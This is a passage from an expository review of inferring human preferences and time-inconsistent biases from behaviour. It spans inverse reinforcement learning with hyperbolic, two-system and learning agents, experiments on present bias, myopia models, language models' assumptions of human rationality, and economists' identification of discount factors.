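An observer who considers a family of possible biases can infer the bias and the preferences together. Evans and colleagues do this with Bayesian inference, using a prior over what the agent values and a model of how it decides to reason back from its behaviour. Shah and colleagues also cite a separate 2015 paper by Evans and Goodman, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, among the methods that can allow for a particular bias.

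The frozen lake gives a simple case of inferring a short horizon together with preferences. An agent walks to the nearer of two rewards. It may prefer the farther one but be unable to see that far, or it may see both and prefer the nearer one. If the observer considers these explanations equally likely and both predict the walk equally well, he cannot learn which is right from this walk or from more walks starting at the same square. He therefore starts the agent at a square close to both rewards, where even a short-sighted agent goes to the one it prefers. If each kind of agent errs 5 per cent of the time and this one goes to the reward it passed up before, the odds are 19 to 1 that it was short-sighted.

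Schultheis and colleagues reverse the ordinary IRL problem, so that the observer knows the rewards and infers the discount function. They derive hyperbolic discounting from uncertainty about risk. Suppose a reward faces a constant risk of disappearing at any moment, and the agent does not know how large that risk is. The longer the reward survives, the lower the agent should estimate the risk to be. Averaging over the possible risks gives a weight of 1/(1 + t/b)^a for a reward t away, where a and b describe the agent's initial beliefs. With a = 1 and b = 1/k, this is the familiar 1/(1 + kt). Hyperbolic discounting is then a reasonable response to an unknown risk and need not be a bias.

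In the investment problem, the agent continuously chooses whether to spend its income for immediate reward or save it to earn interest. Its expected risk starts at 3 per unit of time and falls to 1 after two units. The agent spends at first and starts saving once the expected risk is lower. In the other problem, a point on a line first moves to a small reward nearby, stays there for a while, and later crosses to a larger reward on the far side.

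The observer records when the agent switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally valuable at that moment, so the observer looks for the values of a and b that make them equal at the recorded times. Schultheis and colleagues added random errors to the times and tried a grid of parameter values for each problem. The fit was best near the true values in both problems, but they show this only in plots, so the size of the remaining error is hard to judge.

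Unlike the woman at the gym, their agent is resolute. It plans from the start to become patient later, and then does so. A naive agent with the same discount function would keep spending and keep intending to save soon, as long as its circumstances stayed the same. It would never switch to saving, so a method that learns from switches would have no data about this agent, whose problem is more serious.

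### An agent with two systems

Psychologists often describe decisions as the product of a fast, automatic "system 1" and a slow, deliberate "system 2". *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) turns this description into a model that can plan many steps ahead. In one example, the agent chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 gives the doughnut a reward of 1 and the kale 0, while system 2 gives the doughnut −1 and the kale 1. System 2 makes the choice, but it incurs a penalty of ψ for each unit of reward that it denies system 1.

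Choosing the kale now is worth 1 − ψ and choosing the doughnut is worth −1, so the agent takes the kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the agent chooses today what to eat tomorrow, system 2's discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the reward of the kale, and system 1's discount factor of 0.6 shrinks the penalty for self-control. It then chooses kale for any ψ up to 3.3. An agent with a ψ of 3 would therefore order kale for tomorrow but eat a doughnut today, a preference reversal that occurs even though each system discounts exponentially.

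Peysakhovich put such an agent on a grid with a doughnut and a kale smoothie, and set ψ to 5. The agent eats the doughnut if it starts next to it, but from a distance it walks around the doughnut to the kale. The width of the detour depends on what system 1 expects. In one version, system 1 foresees that system 2 will keep control, and the agent passes one step away from the doughnut. In the other, system 1 always expects to get the doughnut at the next step, so resisting carries a penalty at every square within reach of the doughnut, and the agent stays well away. Peysakhovich calls the first version sophisticated and the second naive, though here the terms describe system 1's expectations about system 2.

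He then recorded 50 walks from each possible starting square and gave them to a standard IRL algorithm, along with the correct discount factors. The algorithm inferred that the agent likes doughnuts, since its model could not otherwise account for an agent that starts next to one and eats it. An assistant that relied on this result would offer the agent a doughnut when system 2 would prefer nothing.

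The adapted algorithm searches for two reward functions, one for each system, that make the recorded walks most probable under the two-system model. It correctly found that only system 1 likes doughnuts when it used the version of the model that matched the agent. It still got the order of preferences right when it used the sophisticated version for a naive agent, but it was as wrong as the standard algorithm when it used the naive version for a sophisticated agent. The search was slow and often got stuck on poor answers, so Peysakhovich had to use a more laborious method of optimisation.

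His model has a clear standard of welfare, but only because he assumes that system 2's rewards are the agent's true ones. In the sophisticated version, the agent behaves exactly as if it were maximising system 2's value plus ψ times system 1's. By this measure, a doughnut eaten now is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and the kale is worth 1, so the standard algorithm is wrong about doughnuts only if system 1's pleasure does not count towards the agent's welfare.

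### Agents that are still learning

People often make choices while they are still learning what they like. Someone new to films may watch a few westerns before finding out that she likes thrillers, and an observer who assumes that every choice reflects her preferences will conclude that she likes westerns.

Hong and colleagues simulated this in the landing game by stopping the agent's training at various stages and having the observer treat the agent as fully trained. Less training led to a larger error in the inferred landing site, but the error again grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

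Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use proofs instead of simulations in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Their observer sees what the learner does but not the rewards it receives, and revises an estimate of the learner's preferences after every step. They ask whether the average error of this estimate shrinks to zero over time.

They first consider a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero. The observer can simply assume that the learner's most recent action is best. In a task with a single repeated choice and rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on this assumption loses at most 1 more in total than the learner. However, as with a perfectly optimal person, the observer cannot learn how much better the best action is, because a learner that always chooses thrillers has no regret even if all films are equally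 good.

An observer can learn more from a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each action and treats the frequencies as though they came from a fully informed agent. If 60 per cent of the films a learner has watched are thrillers, 30 per cent are comedies and 10 per cent are westerns, and λ is 1, the observer infers that thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.7, more than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 more than westerns. The learner's early experiments stay in the count, but they make up a shrinking share of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error also shrinks, at a rate that depends on how fast the learner learns and how rarely it takes its least favourite action.

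These guarantees cover mistakes that go away with experience. The naive woman at the gym is not a no-regret learner, because she would lose 14 on every visit compared with her best plan, however many memberships she bought. An observer who assumed she was one would treat her latest choice as her best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume no discounting, and they leave learners with permanent limitations to future work.

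### Biases chosen by the designer

In all of these tests, the "correct" model is the formula that generated the data. Chan and colleagues' observer used the same altered Bellman equation as the agent, and Peysakhovich's adapted algorithm used the same two systems. Nobody has such a formula for a person. The name of a bias can also be misleading. An observer could pass every test on Chan and colleagues' hyperbolic agent without encountering a preference reversal, and an observer that learned about hyperbolic discounting from Schultheis and colleagues would expect people to become patient as they had planned.

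The designers also chose the form of the reward function, which usually had one unknown number or depended on a few coloured squares. This restriction removed most of the ambiguity that the theorems describe. We don't know in advance what a real person's reward function depends on, so it is unclear whether the small errors in these simulations would stay small.

Real biases also occur together. A woman who puts off exercise may be present-biased, too optimistic about next week and unsure whether she likes the gym. The simulated agents mostly had one bias each, with or without random noise. Even when Shah and colleagues only added noise to the naive hyperbolic agent, the exact planner's score fell from 96 to 48.

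## What experiments with people show

To learn how people discount, experimenters have to offer them real rewards or real work at different times and fit a discount function to their choices. Simulated agents can't provide this evidence because their programmers choose how they discount.

### Juice, money and typing

The simplest design offers a smaller reward sooner or a larger one later, then adds the same delay to both. In Richard Thaler's 1981 example, people who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, describes a similar experiment with thirsty people. When offered some juice immediately or twice as much in five minutes, 60 per cent chose the smaller amount. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30 per cent did. Momentary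 changes in taste can't easily explain a large shift in one direction, because they should make people more patient about as often as less patient.

The discount rates that such experiments imply can look absurd when applied to other decisions. If twice the juice is twice as good, someone who is indifferent between juice now and twice as much in five minutes values juice in five minutes half as much as juice now. An exponential discounter with that rate would value a drink an hour away at 1/4096 of a drink now, and so would not pack water for a walk.

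Many experiments use money because it is easy to measure and pay out. But people enjoy money when they spend it, which may not be the day they receive it. Someone offered 100 dollars today or 110 next week can choose the 110 and still pay for dinner tonight from her savings. Her choice then depends on her bank balance and the interest she could earn, so it is weak evidence of her patience. Present bias can even lead people to receive money later. A sophisticated person may want her money locked away from her future self, and a naive one may keep putting off the paperwork for a better retirement plan.

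Effort is harder than money to shift from one time to another, because people feel it when they do the work. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) followed people's choices about when to work and ran a companion study of choices about money. They found very little inconsistency in the choices about money but significant present bias in the choices about work.

Cerrone et al. (2026) measured present bias about work and about money in the same people. They recruited 138 participants online and included 80 in the main analysis. Over three consecutive days, participants chose how many typing jobs to do that day and on the days still to come, at wages of 1 to 9 pence a job. Each additional job was longer than the last, and all the wages arrived on the third day. Someone who accepts more work for tomorrow than for today at the same wage is present-biased about work. Someone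 who works more on the third day, when the pay comes the same evening, than on the second, when it comes a day later, is present-biased about money.

Participants took on about four more tasks for a future day than for the present one, a difference of 14 per cent. Delaying their pay reduced their work by only half a task, which could easily be due to chance. They also predicted their own later choices, with a small reward for being right, and foresaw about three-quarters of the difference between present and future work.

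The table gives the present bias that Cerrone et al. estimated from these choices and the bias that people seemed to expect of themselves. A value of 1 means no bias.

| | All participants, γ estimated | All participants, γ set to 1 | Median individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| β for work | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Expected β for work | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| β for money | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Expected β for money | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

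Of the pooled estimates, only the β for work is reliably below 1. The predictions suggest that people partly foresee their bias about work, but the fitted model is also consistent with their foreseeing none of it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work now and eight hours in two weeks. With the pooled β of 0.70 to 0.79, the eight hours weigh only as much as 5.6 to 6.3 hours now, so the person puts the work off. With the median individual's β of 0.91, they weigh as much as 7.3 hours, so she does the seven hours today. A system that gave everyone the pooled β would therefore often be wrong about a particular person.

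Estimates varied widely between individuals. Of the 77 participants whom Cerrone et al. could analyse separately, four had a β for work below 0.1 and a few had values well above 2. Some of this spread must be error, since each person answered only 45 questions. About a third of the 77 showed no present bias about work. For money, roughly as many people were biased towards the future as towards the present.

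Earlier experiments that measured people's awareness of their bias had to assume that β was the same for work and money. When Cerrone et al. imposed this assumption on their own data, they got a β of 0.71 and an expected β of 0.74, which would mean that people foresee their bias almost perfectly. The assumption was mistaken, and it made people look more aware of their temptations at work than they were.

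Their literature review cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer, which found the same contrast in studies where people divide a budget between two dates. Studies that used money often found no statistically significant present bias on average, while those that used effort tended to find some.

Even the estimates of present bias for work may be too low. Experimenters usually ask many questions and carry out one answer chosen at random, so any given choice is unlikely to be carried out. On the third day of Cerrone et al.'s experiment, the chance was one in 15. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks, deciding both two days ahead and when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of the choice was certain as well as immediate. If this result holds up, the usual method underestimates present bias in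 daily life, where people normally get what they choose.

Estimated discount rates also change, sometimes drastically, with how much other spending researchers assume, because an extra 20 dollars means less to someone who was going to spend 200 that day anyway. A person's measured patience in one area correlates only weakly with her patience in another, according to two studies that Gabaix and Laibson cite in the paper described below. Cerrone et al. found a correlation of 0.75 between present bias over work and over money, but they estimated both from the same set of choices, so errors in one could carry over into the other.

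A person doesn't seem to have a single discount function, which is a practical difficulty for a system that learns preferences. The system could infer from her choices between payments that she is patient, assume she is equally patient about how she spends her evenings, and wrongly infer from her missed gym sessions that she doesn't care about exercise.

### What a change of mind can prove

People also change their minds because they learn something. Suppose that on Monday a woman can sign up for a long shift or a short one on Saturday. There is a 70 per cent chance that she will be tired, in which case the short shift will be better for her by 1 unit. Otherwise the long shift will be better by 5. On Monday the long shift is better on average, by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, so she signs up for it. If an experimenter lets her revise her choice on Saturday, when she knows whether she is tired,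 she will usually switch to the short shift. She is being consistent, although the switch looks like a failure of will.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that revising an earlier choice is, by itself, little evidence of time inconsistency. Their main result concerns people who have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. An experimenter who doesn't know what such people have learned between the two choices can reject time consistency only if, for some pair of options, the later ranking is *always* the reverse of the earlier one. People keep to their plans at least some of the time, so experiments rarely produce such a result.

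Strack and Taubinsky also show that experimenters can identify inconsistency if they can measure how much people would pay for the option they prefer. On Saturday the woman would pay 1 for the short shift if she were tired and 5 for the long one if she weren't. On average, she values the long shift at 0.8 more than the short one, as she did on Monday. If she were present-biased, she would on average value the short shift more highly relative to the long one on Saturday than on Monday. This is partly why Cerrone et al. offered work at several wages.

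Optimism can produce behaviour similar to that caused by present bias. Someone who always expects to have more free time tomorrow will keep putting things off even if she values tomorrow as much as today. The economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors separated the two explanations in a work experiment by giving people information about their own past choices, to which optimistic and present-biased people should respond differently. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism. They also suggest that this information can reduce procrastination. This is useful for designers of assistants, because showing people a record of their past choices is much less intrusive than restricting their options.

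### Patient people with poor foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who don't discount at all but still behave, on average, exactly like naive hyperbolic discounters. These people care about next year as much as about today, but find it hard to judge how good next year's rewards will be.

In the model, a person imagines a reward that lies t steps away and gets a signal s, which is its true value u plus some random error. The error is zero on average, but its variance grows in proportion to the delay, as σ_ε² × t. She also knows from experience that rewards of this type have an average value of μ and a variance of σ_u². Bayes' rule then gives her best estimate:

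estimate = μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

The further away the reward is, the less she trusts her imagination and the more she relies on the average. If the average is zero, her estimates of a reward truly worth u will have a mean of u/(1 + αt). This is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k, the measure of impatience, even though she is not impatient. Her discounting would look exponential only if the variance of the error rose exponentially with the delay, an assumption that Gabaix and Laibson call heroic.

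They illustrate the idea with a driver who sees a pothole far ahead. Steering around it would cost her 2 and hitting it would cost her 4. Most potholes are small, with an average cost of 1 and a variance of 1, and the error in judging one at that distance has a variance of 9. On average, drivers in her position will estimate the cost of hitting this one at 1 + (4 − 1)/10 = 1.3. That is less than the cost of steering around it, so a driver with this estimate drives on and hits it. She does so because she misjudged the pothole from a distance, not because she cared less about damage two seconds in the future.

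Preference reversals happen in the same way. With α = 1 per day, a reward worth 110 tomorrow seems to be worth 55 on average, so most people will take a reward worth 100 today. If both rewards are 30 days further away, the average estimates are about 3.4 and 3.2, and a small majority will choose the larger. The numbers are the same as for the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, but here people switch because they can now estimate the sooner reward precisely, while their estimate of the later one is still imprecise.

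The woman who bought a gym membership and went home could be this kind of person. At the gym, she can judge precisely how much effort exercising would take, but she has only a vague idea of what being fit would be like.

Gabaix and Laibson prove that an observer could not tell from choices between earlier and later rewards whether people really discount the future. They imagine a "confused social scientist" who assumes that people discount and has plenty of data on how often they choose the earlier reward. He will recover their utility function correctly, up to its scale and starting point. He will also estimate a discount function of 1/(1 + αt), which fits the data perfectly even though the people do not have the preference it describes.

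A system that makes the same mistake could do harm even though it infers the rewards correctly. If it respects the apparent impatience, it will choose small immediate rewards for people who would wait if they knew what was coming. If it treats the impatience as weakness of will, it may try to hold them to their earlier plans. That would also be a mistake unless the system knows more about the future than they do, in which case it should tell them what it knows. Otherwise, they are already making the best use of what they know, and they may learn more before they have to choose.

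Some of the model's predictions differ from those of ordinary discounting. When the average value μ is not zero, the estimated value of an event moves towards μ rather than zero as the event gets further away. With μ = 1 and α = 0.1, an event worth −9 looks pleasant when it is more than 90 steps away, and one worth 0.5 looks better the further off it is. The model also predicts that people will seem more patient if they are good at forecasting, know the situation well or have time to think.

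Gabaix and Laibson cite a good deal of evidence for the last group of predictions. People with higher scores on intelligence tests discount less, and people who have to make a choice while holding other things in mind discount more. In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, giving people an hour before they divided some work lowered their measured discount rate by 16 percentage points. Monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a computer screen, but showed very little discounting when experimenters presented the same trade-off as a foraging problem.

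This evidence makes it hard to believe that measured discount rates reflect only a fixed taste for the present. It is weaker evidence against present bias, since being tired or distracted could also make a temptation harder to resist. Poor foresight is not a very natural explanation of Cerrone et al.'s results, because their participants had practised the typing task before choosing and had to imagine doing it only a day or two later.

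### Who pays to have fewer choices

Demand for commitment devices can sometimes distinguish present bias from poor foresight. A person who knows she is present-biased will pay to restrict her later choices, but someone with poor foresight will not, because she expects to know more later and wants to be free to act on what she learns.

If people pay for a restriction that has no other benefit, poor foresight can't be the whole explanation. If they don't pay, the reason is unclear, because they may have poor foresight, be present-biased and naive, or be sophisticated but want to keep some flexibility in case their circumstances change.

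Researchers have found that some people restrict themselves by setting strict deadlines, putting savings where they can't easily reach them, or signing contracts that press them to work harder. But Gabaix and Laibson point out that markets offer few products whose only purpose is commitment. Personal trainers and apps that block websites are the usual examples, and few people use them. A mortgage also forces people to save, but they take one out to get a house. Most experiments, including that of Augenblick and colleagues, have found only a weak preference for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it.

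Gabaix and Laibson see this as support for their model but acknowledge that naive hyperbolic discounting makes the same prediction. The optimism that Gibson and his co-authors found is a third explanation, since people who expect to have plenty of time tomorrow see no reason to commit themselves in advance.

Even people who want commitment may want it for reasons other than foreseeing their own bias. Cerrone et al. cite a 2022 experiment by Carrera, Royer and colleagues in which making people more aware of their inconsistency could reduce their demand for commitment, whereas demand should have risen if it came from awareness. A system that sees someone buy a time-locked box should therefore treat the purchase as fairly weak evidence that she is sophisticated.

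A more direct method is to ask people what they will do and then see what they do. In two earlier experiments that used it, by Augenblick and Rabin in 2019 and by Fedyk in 2024, people did less work than they had predicted. Cerrone et al. also used this method. People's predictions also help to separate present bias from poor foresight. Someone with only poor foresight has no reason to expect her estimates to shift in a particular direction, because she would already have corrected for any shift she expected. Yet about three-quarters of Cerrone et al.'s participants anticipated the direction of their own bias. The evidence on work therefore favours some real present bias, which people partly foresee but will rarely pay to control.

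Fedyk also found that people predict other people's present bias better than their own. If so, an outside observer could judge someone's temptations better than that person can.

### Inferring preferences from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues tested whether a program could interpret inconsistent choices the way such an observer does. Their simulated walkers move around a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops, one nearer the starting point and one on the direct route to the café.

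The program values each action with a recursion that keeps track of delay:

value(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here d is the number of steps between planning and taking action a. The walker chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule and always acts with d = 0. A naive walker predicts her next action, a′, using a delay of d + 1, while a sophisticated walker predicts it using a delay of 0.

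Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting at the door and disappointing afterwards. Suppose a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −4 a step later, the café is worth 16 a step after arrival, and k is 1. The first doughnut shop is two steps away, the second is three, and the café is five. At the start, the doughnut at the first shop is worth 8/3 − 4/4, or about 1.7, and the café is worth 16/7, or about 2.3, so a naive walker sets out for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 8 − 4/2 = 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 16/4 = 4, so she goes in.

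A consistent person would not take this route. If she wanted a doughnut, she would go to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she would keep walking. A sophisticated walker with the same rewards takes a back street to the café. Even if that adds two steps, the café is worth 16/9, or about 1.8, slightly more than the nearer doughnut.

An observer can also infer from the naive route how strongly the walker likes the café. With the other numbers fixed, the café's reward must be between about 11.7 and 24. If it were lower, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the second one. The observer learns more from her lapse than from a successful trip, much as Chan and colleagues found with their simulated agents.

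A real observer wouldn't know k, λ or the walker's beliefs about which restaurants are open, so Evans and colleagues infer these together with her rewards and whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated. The program starts with uniform priors over a grid of possible values, calculates how probable the observed route would be for every combination, and updates by Bayes' rule. This gives a probability for each possible explanation of the route. For example, a walker who takes the long way to the café may be avoiding doughnuts, or may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

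To find out whether these explanations were sensible, the researchers ran three experiments in which people judged the same routes.

In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either the naive or the sophisticated route. They knew that the walker was fully informed, and they rated four explanations for plausibility from 1 to 3. Both groups rated temptation highest, with the walker giving in to it on the naive route and avoiding it on the sophisticated one. Wanting a change, liking long walks and preferring doughnuts all scored lower. But participants had already seen two earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the café best, and temptation was one of the explanations they were given to rate.

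The second experiment left out the earlier trips and the assurance that the walker knew which restaurants were open. People saw a single route and explained it in their own words. There were 31 answers for the naive route and 40 for the sophisticated one. People mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One person wrote that the walker hadn't known about the closer doughnut shop. The program also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains these routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. Its three most likely kinds of explanation matched people's.

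The third experiment used the three trips described earlier, in which the walker eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once by the longer route. Of 50 people, 54 per cent inferred that the walker preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 points either way for the human figure, and this range includes an even split. The reported interval looks too narrow. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is roughly the standard error, and the 95 per cent interval would be about 14 points either way, from 40 to 68 per cent.

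The two figures also measure different things. If all 50 people had given the café a probability of 0.59 and then named the more likely option, all of them would have named the café. The closeness of 54 and 59 is therefore weak evidence that the program matches human reasoning. The experiment does show that many people don't simply count meals, since anyone who did would have chosen doughnuts.

Even perfect agreement with human judges would not prove the program right about anyone's preferences. The walkers were drawings on a map, with no real preferences to check against, and people who share a mistaken theory of temptation would make the same mistake as a program built on it. Evans and colleagues accept this and call better standards of evaluation a priority for later work. Their approach still has one advantage over a formula chosen by an engineer. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that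 an observer has to bring in some assumptions from outside the observed behaviour, and those that ordinary people use when judging one another are a reasonable place to look.

### What language models expect of people

A developer might hope to get those assumptions from a language model, because it has learned from a large amount of human writing. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3.

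The researchers first asked the models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, and compared the predictions with human choices on 9,831 problems. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the option that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that option and at 0.61 with people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but generally no closer to human behaviour. An analysis of GPT-4 Turbo's answers suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions came closer to human choices.

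In the second test, the models saw 47 decisions in which somebody picked one set of sweets over others, and had to judge how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Taking one sweet in preference to two others, for example, suggests a strong liking. GPT-4o's ranking of the 47 decisions had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking that people gave in an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, when the options were electric shocks instead of sweets.

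GPT-4o matched people here because people also treat one another as rational. In the sweets task, people's judgements correlated at 0.98 with a model that applies Bayes' rule and assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, essentially the standard assumption in IRL. Evans and colleagues found that people readily explain behaviour by temptation, but a single choice between bags of sweets offers no sign of it. The subjects in that study also preferred other explanations until they had some evidence of what the walker liked.

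Liu and colleagues conclude that developers have to decide whether a model should match how people behave or how people expect one another to behave. A system that infers preferences needs to match actual behaviour, at least in its behavioural model. But people rating its answers might well prefer a system that matches their expectations, because its inferences would look like their own.

These language models are now old, and newer ones may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models a wide range of experiments designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, the models' answers became more like people's as the models became larger or more advanced. In tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer. These experiments tested the models' own choices rather than what they expect of people, so the findings don't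 overturn Liu and colleagues' result. A model could show present bias in its own choices and still assume that a woman who skips the gym doesn't want to exercise. Liu and colleagues could not have detected that mistake, because none of their gambles or sweets involved a delay.

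## Economists' estimates of discounting from real choices

Economists who study medical screening or petrol sales have to work with the choices people happened to face. Costs, benefits and delays may all vary together in these choices, or not vary at all, whereas an experimenter can delay a reward by a week and change nothing else. But the stakes are real, and economists don't have to guess whether people behave the same way outside a laboratory.

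Economists analyse these records with *dynamic discrete choice models*, their counterpart of IRL. These models also use a Markov decision process, but economists call the rewards utilities. In a well-known example from 1987, John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who looked after a fleet of buses. In each period Zurcher could keep a bus running or replace its engine, and his payoff from running it depended on its mileage since the last replacement.

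The two fields interpret noise differently. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a woman who usually exercises but goes home one evening has made a mistake. In a dynamic discrete choice model, each option carries a random amount of extra utility that she can see and the economist can't, so she may have gone home because she had a cold. Under the usual assumption about these random amounts, her choice probabilities are the same as in the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1, so no record of her behaviour can show which account is right. In the economists' model, she makes no mistakes unless someone adds a bias, such as present bias.

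### Why any discount factor fits

Suppose a woman can give up 1 unit of value now for a benefit worth b that arrives one period later, and she accepts 73 per cent of the time. If her log-odds of accepting equal the difference in value between accepting and refusing, then accepting is worth about 1 more to her, since ln(73/27) is about 1. So γb − 1 = 1, where γ is her discount factor, and any positive γ fits her choices equally well if b = 2/γ. She may be perfectly patient (γ = 1) and value the benefit at 2, or she may have a γ of 0.5 and value it at 4.

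The two descriptions can lead to different advice. If the price rises to 3, both predict that she will buy 27 per cent of the time. But a helper who gives the future full weight would tell her to buy if the benefit is worth 4 to her and not if it is worth 2.

Rust (in 1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (in 2002) proved in general that, whatever discount factor γ below 1 an economist assumes, some utility function exactly reproduces every observed choice probability. When the task has a last period, the economist can construct this function by working backwards. In the last period there is no future to discount, so the log-odds of the choices give the utilities directly. One period earlier, the economist calculates the value of what follows each option, discounts it by the assumed γ, subtracts it from the log-odds, and treats the remainder as the utility of choosing the option now.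 If the assumed γ is too low, the utilities inferred for early choices include the future value that was not subtracted.

Allowing for present bias makes this worse. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the same construction works for any pair of β and γ when people are sophisticated. (The text dates from May 2020, although it appeared in 2025.)

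### Changing the future but not the present

The two explanations of the woman's purchases predict different behaviour if the benefit is delayed by another period. Accepting is then worth γ²b − 1. If γ = 1 and b = 2, this is still 1, so she should still accept 73 per cent of the time. If γ = 0.5 and b = 4, it is 0, so she should accept half the time. Her immediate cost is the same in both offers, so any change in her behaviour must come from how she weighs the future.

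This works only because the observer knows that the cost is 1. If he also had to infer the cost, acceptance rates of 73 and 50 per cent would equally fit a cost of 9, a γ of 0.9 and a benefit of about 11. Economists rarely know such costs, so they need another way to find out how much is at stake in the future.

An *exclusion restriction* is an assumption that some variable affects a person's future payoffs but not her present one. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) shows that each such restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. Applied researchers had already used the idea informally. Abbring and Daljord note that researchers had more often fixed the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, or let an arbitrarily chosen utility formula determine it.

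In a 2015 study of American drug insurance by Finkelstein and colleagues, patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their total for the year was between 275 and 2,510 dollars, then the full cost until the total reached 5,726 dollars. Late in the year, a patient at 1,000 dollars and another at 2,400 pay the same share of today's prescription, but the second will soon pay full price. A myopic patient cuts back only after passing 2,510 dollars. If patients cut back before then, they are looking ahead, and the size of the cut is evidence of how much weight they give to future costs.

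In 2018, Rossi studied another example, a petrol station's reward scheme. Customers bought petrol more often as they got closer to a reward, although the petrol was presumably no more useful to them. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose customers can collect a reward next week if they fill their card by the end of this week. Customers who cannot fill their card in time buy petrol 50 per cent of the time this week, and those one purchase short buy it 80 per cent of the time. The difference in log-odds is ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39.

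The economist can work out what a full card is worth from next week's choices. Customers drive past 5 per cent of the time with a full card and half the time without one. In this kind of model, the average gain from having a choice, compared with always driving past, is minus the logarithm of the probability of driving past. That is 3.00 with a full card and 0.69 without one, a difference of 2.30. The discount factor is therefore 1.39/2.30, or about 0.6 per week.

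#### More than one answer

In the petrol example nothing happens after next week, so the equation has a single solution. In longer problems, the value of being in a given state next period depends on the discount factor, so several discount factors may fit the same choices. In one of Abbring and Daljord's numerical examples, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. A person who cares little about the future can respond in the same way as someone who cares a great deal about it, if her choice makes a much bigger difference to her future.

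A second exclusion restriction can help. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the first restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But this assumes that the economist knows the choice probabilities exactly. When Abbring and Daljord changed the probabilities so slightly that they stayed the same to two decimal places, no discount factor satisfied both restrictions. Once they allowed for sampling error, the data were consistent with discount factors from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91. The average of these ranges lies outside both, so in many tasks a system that reported it would be wrong about everyone.

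Some problems, including Zurcher's, have only one solution. When he replaces an engine, the mileage goes back to zero, so what happens afterwards doesn't depend on how worn the old engine was. This removes the part of the equation that causes multiple solutions. But the exclusion restriction is doubtful in his case, because it requires two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run.

#### Margarine

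Daljord and two co-authors applied the method to margarine purchases. Households tend to stick with the brand they bought last, so a household that thinks ahead should be wary of getting used to an expensive one. The exclusion restriction is that rival brands' prices don't affect how much a household benefits from the brand it buys today, but they help predict what it will face later. According to Abbring and colleagues, the estimated discount factor was 0.41 per week.

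Taken literally, this means that a saving four weeks away counts for less than 3 per cent as much as a saving today. The same households probably don't treat their rent or holidays this way. Perhaps shoppers just don't think about next month's margarine prices, in which case 0.41 mostly measures how much attention they pay rather than how patient they are.

### Telling present bias from impatience

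Delaying the benefit shows how patient the woman in the first example is, but not whether she is present-biased, because β shrinks the benefit by the same factor whether it is one period away or two. To tell whether she is, the observer also needs to see what she agrees to in advance, when both the cost and the benefit are in the future.

The table gives the probability that she accepts each of three offers, under three descriptions that fit the first offer equally well. These probabilities hold if her choices are equally noisy in all three cases and she can't back out of an agreement.

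| Description | Pay now, benefit next period | Pay now, benefit in two periods | Agree now to pay next period, benefit in two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, benefit worth 2 (β = 1, γ = 1) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Impatient, benefit worth 4 (β = 1, γ = 0.5) | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| Present-biased, benefit worth 4 (β = 0.5, γ = 1) | 73% | 73% | 82% |

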